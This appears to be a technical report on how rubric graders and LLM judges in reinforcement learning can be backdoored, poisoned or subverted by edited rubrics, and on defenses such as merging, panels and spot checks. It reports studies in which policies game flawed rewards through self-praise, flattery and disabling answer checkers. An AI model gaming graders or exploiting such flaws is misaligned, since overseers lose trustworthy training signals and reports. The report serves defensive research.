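# Grader designs that limit the damage from one compromised judge or rubric

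## How rubric graders set rewards and where they can be compromised

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large body of documents. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model (the *policy*) writes answers to prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For several years the reward came mostly from a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Increasingly it comes from a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria, and a *judge*, a language model that reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The rubric, the judge and the rule that turns the judge's decisions into one number make up the *grader*.

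Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, even when the reward results from a mistake or sabotage. How far the damage can spread depends on how the reward is set.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure. Each prompt has its own rubric. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give, over the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The rubric for it has seven criteria. The two heaviest, with a weight of 5 each, require the correct formula for the total deficit and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents in those four hours. The judge takes the criteria one at a time and answers yes (1) or no (0), and the score is the share of the total weight that the response has earned:

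$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ the judge's decision on it. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for things a response should avoid; the response earns the absolute value of the weight when the judge finds the fault absent. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long answers with citations, the judge can also give half credit. Gunjal and colleagues tried a version in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their tests, but the judge weighs the criteria itself, so nobody can recompute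 the score from a list of decisions.

A score of 0.6 means little until one knows what else the policy might have written. So the policy writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and the algorithm compares them. A common choice of algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, GRPO computes

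$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This step is *group standardization*, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of response $i$. A positive advantage means the response scored above its group's average. If all the responses score the same, the spread in the denominator is zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to replace a spread near zero with a small constant. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt contributes no reward signal.

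GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in it. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To keep the steps small, the objective stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved in the favored direction by more than a set ratio, and a separate penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself. Because all tokens share the same advantage, when only the last sentence satisfies a criterion, the reward for it also reinforces everything before that sentence.

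### Four responses and five criteria

In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a four-year-old with a temperature of 38.5 °C. The rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 20: the response lists warning signs that call for a doctor (5), gives the dose of a fever medicine by body weight (5), warns against aspirin (4), recommends fluids (3) and uses plain wording (3). The policy writes four responses.

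| Response | Warning signs (5) | Dose by weight (5) | No aspirin (4) | Fluids (3) | Plain wording (3) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 16/20 = 0.80 | +1.34 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 12/20 = 0.60 | +0.45 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | no | 8/20 = 0.40 | −0.45 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | 4/20 = 0.20 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.224. (That is with division by four. Some software divides by three, which gives 0.258 and shrinks the largest advantages to ±1.16.)

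If the judge makes one mistake and credits Response 2, which mentions a dose but does not tie it to body weight, that response's score rises to 0.85. The four advantages become +0.87, +1.06, −0.60 and −1.33. Training now reinforces Response 2 the most, despite its incomplete dosing advice.

A *planted criterion*, one that somebody inserts or rewords to reward unwanted behavior, can have a larger effect with less weight. Late in training, for example, all four responses might satisfy the same criteria and score 16 out of 20, so their advantages are all zero. Suppose somebody then adds a sixth criterion, with a weight of 1, that rewards naming a certain brand of medicine, and one response names it. That response now scores 17/21 and the others 16/21, a difference of less than 0.05, but standardization turns these scores into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The planted criterion has under 5%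 of the total weight, yet it determines the entire update for that prompt and produces a larger advantage than any in the table above.

A small weight is therefore a poor safeguard. It limits a planted criterion only while the legitimate criteria still separate the responses, and they may stop doing so. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average training score of 98% late in one run on medical prompts. When nearly every response earns nearly every point, scores differ mainly on the few criteria that only some responses meet.

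### Why the method spread

Reinforcement learning had its clearest successes where a program can check the answer, for example by matching a mathematical result or running tests on code. Medical advice and research summaries have no such check. The older substitute is a reward model fitted to human preferences, which needs many comparisons and, as Gunjal and colleagues note, tends to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric breaks quality into criteria that a person can read and edit. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this legibility and control as main reasons for the method's appeal.

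Rubric-based training also works. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's unaided 1-to-10 rating. In 2026, Yang and colleagues called rubric-based training a standard way to handle tasks without verifiable answers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies rubric grading to a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped its conventional reward models, trained on rubric-guided data, and used the policy as its own judge. Training improved the policy's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring from few human labels. But because the same model fills both roles, the judge is likely to share the policy's blind spots.

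### Who can reach which part

Here, a part of the grader is *compromised* when an insider or outsider has deliberately altered it so that the grader rewards something its owner does not want. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) divides a judging system into the model, the prompt with its criteria, and the processing of the model's output. For a grader used in training, it helps to separate the rubric from the rest of the prompt and to add to the list the human labels that developers use to train or test the judge.

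| Part | What an alteration can do | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge weights (the model's learned parameters) | Attach a high score to a hidden trigger | Model provider; data supplier, through the judge's training data; employee with access to the stored model |
| Judge prompt | Make every decision more lenient, or lenient on one subject | Employee; model provider, where it adds instructions of its own |
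| Rubric text | Add, delete, reword or reweight criteria | Rubric vendor; employee; provider of a model that writes rubrics |
| Combining rule | Change how decisions, judges or other signals add up to a reward | Employee |
| Human labels | Teach the judge a wrong preference, or make a bad judge pass its test | Data supplier and its annotators; employee |

An attacker can influence a judge's weights without direct access to them. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes planting hidden triggers in judges and ranks attackers by what they control. The weakest can only post text on websites and hope that a developer collects it. A dishonest annotator chooses both the text and its label. The strongest attacker supplies the finished weights, for instance through a public download site or as a saboteur inside the company. A developer who rents a judge over the internet faces another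 risk, because the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

Rubric text takes the least skill to compromise. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an editor who can change only the rubric's wording, with no access to the judge's weights and no control over the prompts or responses. In the bicarbonate rubric, the reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents and recommends 150 as a safe start. Changing 150 to 780 in one criterion would make the grader reward an overdose. A reviewer without medical training would probably not notice, and the number of criteria makes careful review unlikely anyway. The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 prompts and about 155,000 criteria, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote.

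Text in a response can act as an instruction to the judge that reads it, so an attacker can compromise the judge without any access to the grader. Al Masoud and colleagues list such prompt injections among the known attacks, and a policy could learn the same trick by chance during training.

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

Graders also go wrong without anyone intending it. In *reward hacking*, the policy raises its score by exploiting grader errors without doing the task better. This requires no plan, because some responses trigger a grader error by chance and score higher, and the training update then makes similar responses more likely.

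Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of such errors. Sometimes the judge credits a criterion that stronger judges reject, as in the dosing mistake above. Other times the judge applies each criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important. For example, none of the five fever criteria penalizes a false statement, so Response 1 could add an invented drug interaction and still score 0.80. A better judge fixes the first kind of error but not the second.

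The combining rule can also fail without an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

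Most experiments on flawed graders study accidental flaws of this sort. Ding and colleagues observe that earlier work on reward hacking typically treats the evaluator as fixed and asks how to cope with its biases. An ordinary check has a fair chance of catching an accidental flaw, but a saboteur can look for a change that the checks miss. Ding and colleagues did find rubric edits that pass validation and still shift the judge's preferences. A defense that works against honest mistakes may therefore do much worse against someone who knows how it works.

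### What it means to limit the damage

A grader design can limit how much a compromised judge or criterion moves the policy by reducing its influence on the reward. Success depends on how much the advantages change, since raw scores can mislead. Averaging three judges cuts each judge's share of the score to a third. But if the two uncompromised judges each give every response the same score, standardization restores the third judge's preference to full size. A majority vote on each criterion avoids this whenever the two uncompromised judges agree.

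A design can also detect a fault by using a signal that the faulty part does not influence. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, had three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-score the policy's responses, and did not use those scores as rewards. Detection alone does not change the policy, which may have already learned from the faulty reward by the time anyone checks.

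The remaining option is to trace the fault to its source and undo its effects. OpenAI had to do this when its models began mentioning goblins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the same habit.

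Five designs combine these aims in different ways. A panel combines scores from judges in different model families (models from separate developers, with separate training data and methods) so that one judge's error counts for less. Rotating rubrics change the rewarded criteria during training, while held-out rubrics reserve some criteria for checking the policy. In human spot checks, people re-grade a sample of the judge's decisions. Tamper-evident provenance records show who wrote, changed and approved each rubric and which training runs used it. The last design assigns rubric writing and judge operation to different people or firms so that nobody controls every step needed to change a reward.

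## Experiments with a backdoored or biased judge

The harm from a bad judge depends on how wrong its scores are and how much of the error the policy learns. No experiment here measures both for a sabotaged judge. Tong and colleagues sabotaged a judge but did not train a policy on its scores. Two studies from 2026 trained policies, but the flaws in their judges were simulated or accidental.

### A judge with a hidden trigger

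A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a particular feature, the *trigger*, appears in its input. Tong and colleagues put a backdoor into a judge based on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They trained the judge to rate answers from 1 to 5, using 100,000 graded examples, some of which they had altered to pair the trigger with the top rating. They also trained the attacker's model to include the trigger in every answer, then had the judge rate that model's answers to 80 questions.

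Attackers who altered 10% of the examples raised the mean rating more when they had more access. An attacker who controlled only the text raised it from 1.31 to 2.33. A dishonest annotator, who controlled both the text and the labels, raised it from 1.35 to 2.96. The strongest attacker, who could also choose which examples to alter, raised it from 1.51 to 4.90. GPT-4o-mini, the outside reference, rated the answers about 1.6. These figures are for the most conspicuous kind of trigger. With two subtler kinds, controlling only the text did not raise the ratings.

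The attacker with full access could raise a poor model's rating close to the maximum by altering 1% of the examples. Tong and colleagues report a rise from 1.4 to 4.6 in their main text, which is the tripling they headline, but their appendix gives a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than a doubling.

Ordinary quality checks would not reliably catch the backdoor. In the appendix, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers halved at 1% poisoning but did not change at 10%, and with only 80 questions these figures are noisy. Detectors built for the purpose also did poorly. One that looks for improbable words flagged 94% of the answers with the conspicuous trigger, but also 83% of the clean ones. Another compared the judge's written reasons with its rating and flagged clean answers more often than triggered ones.

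### Averaging the weights of two judges

The defense that Tong and colleagues recommend is *model merging*, which averages the weights of two judges that started from the same base model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ for the changes that each judge's own training made, the merged judge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\delta_A)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\delta_B)=\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_B$$

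Merging halves each judge's changes, including those that encode the backdoor, and Tong and colleagues attribute the defense's success to this dilution. Merging takes almost no computation. Developers of judges already use it to combine the skills of rating one answer (*pointwise* judging) and picking the better of two (*pairwise* judging). Tong and colleagues merged one judge of each kind, both trained on poisoned data.

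In the table below, attack success for a pointwise judge is the share of the attacker's answers that get the top rating. For a pairwise judge, it is the share of comparisons that the attacker's model wins against Gemma-9B.

| Attacker's access | Pointwise, poisoned | Pointwise, merged | Pairwise, clean judge | Pairwise, poisoned | Pairwise, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.3% | 1.3% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
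| Text and labels | 25.0% | 0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 93.8% | 0% | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

The near-zero attack success in the paper's abstract comes from the pointwise results. In pairwise judging, merging cut the strongest attack's success rate from 95% to 58.8%, and the attacker's model still won more than twice as often as it did under a clean judge. Against the weakest attacker, merging made the result worse. Merging is therefore not a reliable defense for a developer who sets rewards by comparing pairs of responses.

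Merging requires the judges' weights, so a developer who can only access a judge through an API cannot use it. Merging two judges should also do little against a backdoor that was already in their common base model, because averaging keeps the base weights $\theta_0$ at full strength.

Further training on clean examples also helped. It reduced pointwise success from 93.8% to 6.3%, although the mean rating stayed at 2.79, compared with 1.62 after merging. It also requires examples the developer knows are clean.

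### From a poisoned reward to a poisoned policy

The attacker's model in these tests showed the trigger in every answer because the attacker had trained it to. A policy at the start of reinforcement learning has not had this training, and an older experiment suggests how much that matters. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked a reward model by altering some of the human choices it learned from, so that harmful answers would score well whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt.

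Altering just 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. The policies trained on its scores, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters, were harder to corrupt and picked up the harmful behavior only when about 5% of the data was altered. A second pass through the training prompts lowered this threshold to 3%, as did restricting the attack to one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the poisoned prompts would come up again during reinforcement learning, which a developer can prevent by using different prompts for that stage than for training the reward model.

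### A judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed the damage through rubric-based training. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bias of known size to the score of an ordinary judge:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, between 0 and 1. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if it finds a chosen feature in the response and to 0 otherwise. The policy is trained on the sum $J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$, but the experimenters can track the two terms separately. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The bonus $\alpha b$ simulates a preference that a judge might have by accident, not an attack, but it has the same arithmetic effect as a planted criterion with a third of the total weight (0.5 out of 1.5).

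Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical and instruction-following prompts. In each run, the biased score favored one of four features: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. They placed the onset of hacking at the step where both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

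| Prompts | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical | Fixed layout | none | – | – |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
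| Instructions | Warm closings | none | – | – |

The test scores come from HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, for the others. Training without a bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six runs with hacking ended with lower scores than the unbiased run, and four ended below the untrained model.

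Self-praise did the most damage on both tests and took the longest to appear. A developer who watched only the first 400 steps would have missed it, and some evaluations would not have revealed it even at the end. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model gave higher scores to the same habits that the bias had rewarded.

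They explain the order of the onsets by the odds ratio in the table, which compares how common the feature was in good responses (unbiased score above 0.5) and in the rest during the first 60 steps. When the ratio is high, the feature tends to come with good work, so ordinary training reinforces it too. In both sets of prompts, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset, though each set had only three runs.

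A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. When the bonus was for particular words in medical answers, hacking began at step 70 with $\alpha=1$, step 91 with $\alpha=0.5$ and step 133 with $\alpha=0.3$. Designs that only shrink a bad judge's share of the reward, as adding more judges does, may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

A language-model agent can detect this kind of hacking from training logs. Wang and colleagues gave one the prompts, rubrics, responses and combined scores, but not the separate bias term. In five of the six runs with hacking, it placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference onset, for about five cents a run. Simpler monitors, which looked at sampled steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of those six runs. The test included no runs without hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

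No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings: warm closings in instruction following and a fixed layout in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to encounter the bonus, but they did not test this.

### Which flaw the policy learns

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied the role of rarity directly. Their judges compare a math answer with a reference answer, without a rubric. Such judges sometimes accept a response that contains no mathematics at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. These flaws are natural, so this study does not concern deliberate attack either. For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues calculated an *exposure* before training:

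$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 here), and $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Their product estimates how many responses per step receive an undeserved reward at the start of training.

In one run, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of its responses, giving an exposure of about 1.4. The judge accepted a second pattern 61% of the time, but the policy produced it in 2.13% of its responses, giving an exposure of 3.3. The policy learned the second pattern first, by step 60.

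The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore first *seeded* them by fine-tuning the policy (training it to imitate examples) on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across runs. They then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without seeding.

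In all 12 runs where hacking appeared, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and had been the most common at the start in only two. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to which flaw the policy will find first, but it separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones fairly well. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranked above a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time when patterns were ranked by false-positive rate, and 97.4% of the time when they were ranked by exposure.

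A judge's overall accuracy did not predict hacking. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy led to hacking in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy did so in only one of three. Fixing a single flaw helped little. In two later runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, but the policy exploited a different one, 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

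All the hacking occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Group standardization explains this because it gives an undeserved reward more weight on problems where honest success is rare. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. The judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, for advantages of roughly 1.9 and 0.7.

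### Rare behavior and earlier training

Exposure is a product, so it is zero if the policy never produces the pattern. Somebody who corrupts a judge can make it accept a chosen behavior 100% of the time but can't directly control how often the policy tries that behavior. In the 36 runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. If the judge always accepted a pattern, it would still have to appear in about one response in 130 to reach that exposure. The unseeded policy produced all 14 patterns combined at about one-seventieth of that rate, and the three control runs showed no hacking. A judge can reinforce only what the policy already does, so a rare behavior is hard to implant through the judge alone.

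This protection is limited. The threshold comes from one small model on math problems, and a longer run gives a rare behavior more chances to appear. The threshold also applies only to the first pattern that a policy learns. In three later runs with two seeded patterns, a pattern with an initial exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 eventually displaced the first one learned, because the judge accepted it more often. Many unwanted behaviors are also not rare. Most policies already sometimes flatter or pad their answers, and the warm closings in the medical runs of Wang and colleagues took only 68 steps to spread.

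How common a behavior is at the start does not determine how soon it spreads either. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to cheat in half of their responses. The order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate (the size of each update) all changed how long this took.

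Earlier training can also supply the missing behavior, even by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the program that checks the answers. The reward came from that program, with no judge involved. Under reinforcement learning alone, six of eight models never learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned these six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not solve a puzzle. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, but solutions that disabled the check also passed, so about 1.2% of the examples showed cheating.

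After the same reinforcement learning as before, one of the six models cheated on 96% of puzzles. Another cheated on more than 80% during training, the smaller models stayed below 20%, and one larger model hardly cheated. For most of these models, fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to make a flaw in the reward exploitable. An attacker with access to both the fine-tuning data and the judge could do the same on purpose, so a developer who audits only the judge can miss the tampered fine-tuning data.

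## Experiments with a rubric edited to shift a judge's preferences

A harmful change to a rubric can look like an improvement. Ding and colleagues tested how much damage someone can do by changing only the rubric's wording when the developer checks each new rubric before using it.

### An edit that passes the check

The judge in this setting compares two answers at a time. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer that the dataset labels as better, so random guessing would score 50%. The developer measures accuracy on one dataset, the *benchmark*, but also uses the judge on another kind of prompt, the *target domain*, where nobody checks its accuracy.

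Let $A_{\text{bench}}(R)$ and $A_{\text{target}}(R)$ be the judge's accuracy on each when it uses rubric $R$. An edit that turns the original rubric $R_0$ into $R'$ causes *rubric-induced preference drift* if

$$A_{\text{bench}}(R')\ge A_{\text{bench}}(R_0)-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{target}}(R')<A_{\text{target}}(R_0)$$

The first condition means that the edit passes the developer's check, within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The second means that the edit does harm where the developer does not check.

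The rubrics in this study are prose instructions for comparing two answers, unlike the weighted yes-or-no criteria in the bicarbonate example. The original helpfulness rubric is one paragraph that lists qualities for the judge to consider, such as relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail. A reasonable person could defend the policies in two of the edited rubrics. One, for helpfulness, treats unrequested information as a flaw and breaks ties in favor of the shorter answer. The other, for safety, ranks a bare refusal of a harmful request above a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request.

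Almost every sentence differs between the two helpfulness rubrics, so a line-by-line comparison would reveal the edits, but their effect on the judge is hard to predict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls such edits subtle, which is accurate only for their effect.

Reading the rubrics for quality does not help either. Ding and colleagues had a separate language model compare each edited rubric with the original 30 times, without telling it which was which. It preferred the edited one every time in all four settings, so sloppy wording is an unlikely cause of the drift. The result is weaker evidence that a careful reviewer would be fooled, because the model was told to favor helpfulness rubrics with clear priorities and no bias toward long answers, and the edited rubrics amply provided both.

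### Losses in the target domain

Two of the four settings concern helpfulness, with UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers, as the benchmark and either real-world questions or creative writing from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena as the target. The other two concern harmlessness and pair existing safety datasets. The table shows accuracy in the target domain under the original and edited rubrics, measured on 1,000 pairs not used to choose the edit.

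| Target domain | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions (helpfulness) | 61.9% → 52.4% | 63.5% → 58.3% | 61.1% → 54.1% |
| Creative writing (helpfulness) | 59.1% → 54.5% | 60.1% → 58.0% | 59.6% → 54.7% |
| RMB (harmlessness) | 82.6% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 60.5% | 73.1% → 54.3% |
| SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 69.8% → 62.7% | 62.6% → 59.4% | 66.9% → 63.0% |

Accuracy fell in all twelve cases. The largest losses were 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness, both with Qwen3-14B. On the benchmarks, accuracy rose in eight of the twelve cases and never fell by more than 1.5 points. In the worst case, Qwen's choices on RMB became little better than chance while its benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have adopted the edit as an improvement.

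The editor had worked only with Qwen's decisions, but Gemma and DeepSeek also drifted when given the same rubric, so the fault lies largely in the rubric rather than in one judge. Ding and colleagues repeated the exercise with edits prepared on a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, and target accuracy again fell for every judge in every setting. In both helpfulness domains, DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, lost more accuracy (8.9 and 7.5 points) than Gemma-3-12B (4.4 and 5.5). Ding and colleagues describe the harmlessness results of this round as mixed because they measured the gap between benchmark and target accuracy. Where target accuracy starts out higher than benchmark accuracy, that gap can shrink as target accuracy falls.

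An attacker can therefore prepare an edit on a freely available model and never touch the developer's own judge.

Some of the lost accuracy is a matter of taste, where the judge's new choice isn't obviously wrong. One user asked which service to restart on a laptop and requested a short answer. The judge chose the longer reply under the original rubric and the shorter one under the edited rubric. For the prompt "Do you cheat when playing games?", the dataset's label favors a denial with a few words about fairness over a plain denial, but under the edited rubric the judge chose the plain denial. A developer who wants the judge to follow the labels has still lost control of its preferences.

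Drift also occurred with rewordings that a language model had produced without seeing any results. Qwen lost between 2.1 and 4.7 points across the four target domains with these rewordings. Ding and colleagues still looked at target results when choosing among them, so the figures make it plausible that an honest revision could cause drift but don't measure how often that happens.

### Policies trained on the altered judgments

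To test whether training would pass the drift on to a policy, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers from each domain, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They then trained policies on each set of labels by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without computing a reward for new responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies on 1,000 new prompts per domain. The table shows how often it preferred the policy trained on the edited rubric's labels, for a base model with 8 billion parameters. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

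| Source of training pairs | Source of test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The first row is the most troubling because its policies learned only from benchmark pairs, on which the edited rubric had matched or beaten the original, and still did worse on benchmark prompts. Ding and colleagues point out that training changes the answers a policy writes while the validation set stays fixed.

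The direction of the errors probably matters as well. Suppose a judge picks the labeled answer in 70 of 100 pairs with either of two rubrics, so its accuracy is the same. With the first rubric, 15 of the 30 errors favor the shorter answer and 15 favor the longer one, so their effects on length roughly cancel. With the second, all 30 favor the shorter answer, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

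The policies picked up the habits that the edited rubrics favored. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether it knew of a certain project, the helpfulness policy replied only "Yes", while the policy from the original rubric went on to describe the project. The harmlessness policy refused to discuss which physical features people find attractive in a partner. DeepSeek was instructed to put carrying out the request first when the request was harmless, so the low harmlessness figures partly reflect needless refusals and do not show that the policy had become dangerous.

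DeepSeek-V3 had also written the edited rubrics, so it was not a fully independent evaluator. But two separate reward models also preferred the policy from the original rubric, typically in about 60% of comparisons on target prompts.

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, replacing the rubric afterwards cannot reverse the trained drift. This is true in the narrow sense that a new rubric does not change weights that training has already altered. Retraining a damaged policy on labels from the original rubric might repair it, but Ding and colleagues did not test this. They also did not use reinforcement learning, which would give the policy more chances to find what an edited rubric overrates.

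### Three attempted repairs

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. They showed the judge two or four examples of correct decisions under the original rubric, none of them from the target domain. They took a majority vote of Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. Finally, they required any edit to the rubric to preserve accuracy on a second benchmark as well as the first. The table gives target accuracy in percent, with Qwen as the judge except in the vote.

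| Target domain | Original rubric | Edited rubric | Two examples | Four examples | Vote of three | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 61.9 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Creative writing | 59.1 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.8 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 65.0 |

Example decisions barely helped Qwen and had inconsistent effects on Gemma. Four examples raised Gemma's accuracy on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, but two examples lowered its accuracy on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

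The vote recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points compared with Qwen alone, the judge for which the editor had prepared the rubrics. These figures overstate the benefit of voting, because in all four domains at least one of the three judges did better alone under the edited rubric than the three did together.

Voting removes mistakes that judges make separately. An edited rubric gives every judge the same reason to choose the wrong answer. If each of three judges errs on a given pair with probability $q$, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority errs with probability

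$$q^2(3-2q)$$

When $q$ is 0.3, the vote's error rate is about 0.22, so the vote helps. When the rubric pushes $q$ up to 0.7, the vote's error rate is about 0.78, which is worse than a single judge's. Adding judges from other model families makes their own errors more independent, but they all still read the same rubric, so the panel can't outvote a bad rubric the way it can outvote one bad judge.

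The second benchmark was the most useful of the three safeguards. It cut the loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 on real-world questions and from 7.1 to 4.8 on SafeRLHF, and it roughly halved the loss in creative writing. It did not reduce the loss on RMB, because the most damaging edit also passed the new check, raising Qwen's accuracy on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%.

This test also favored the defender, because Ding and colleagues applied the stricter check to existing edits and did not prepare new ones to get past it. An editor who knew about the second benchmark could take it into account. Labeled pairs from the target domain would expose the loss directly, but the developer would need them for every domain where the judge is used.

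### Whether a better judge would resist

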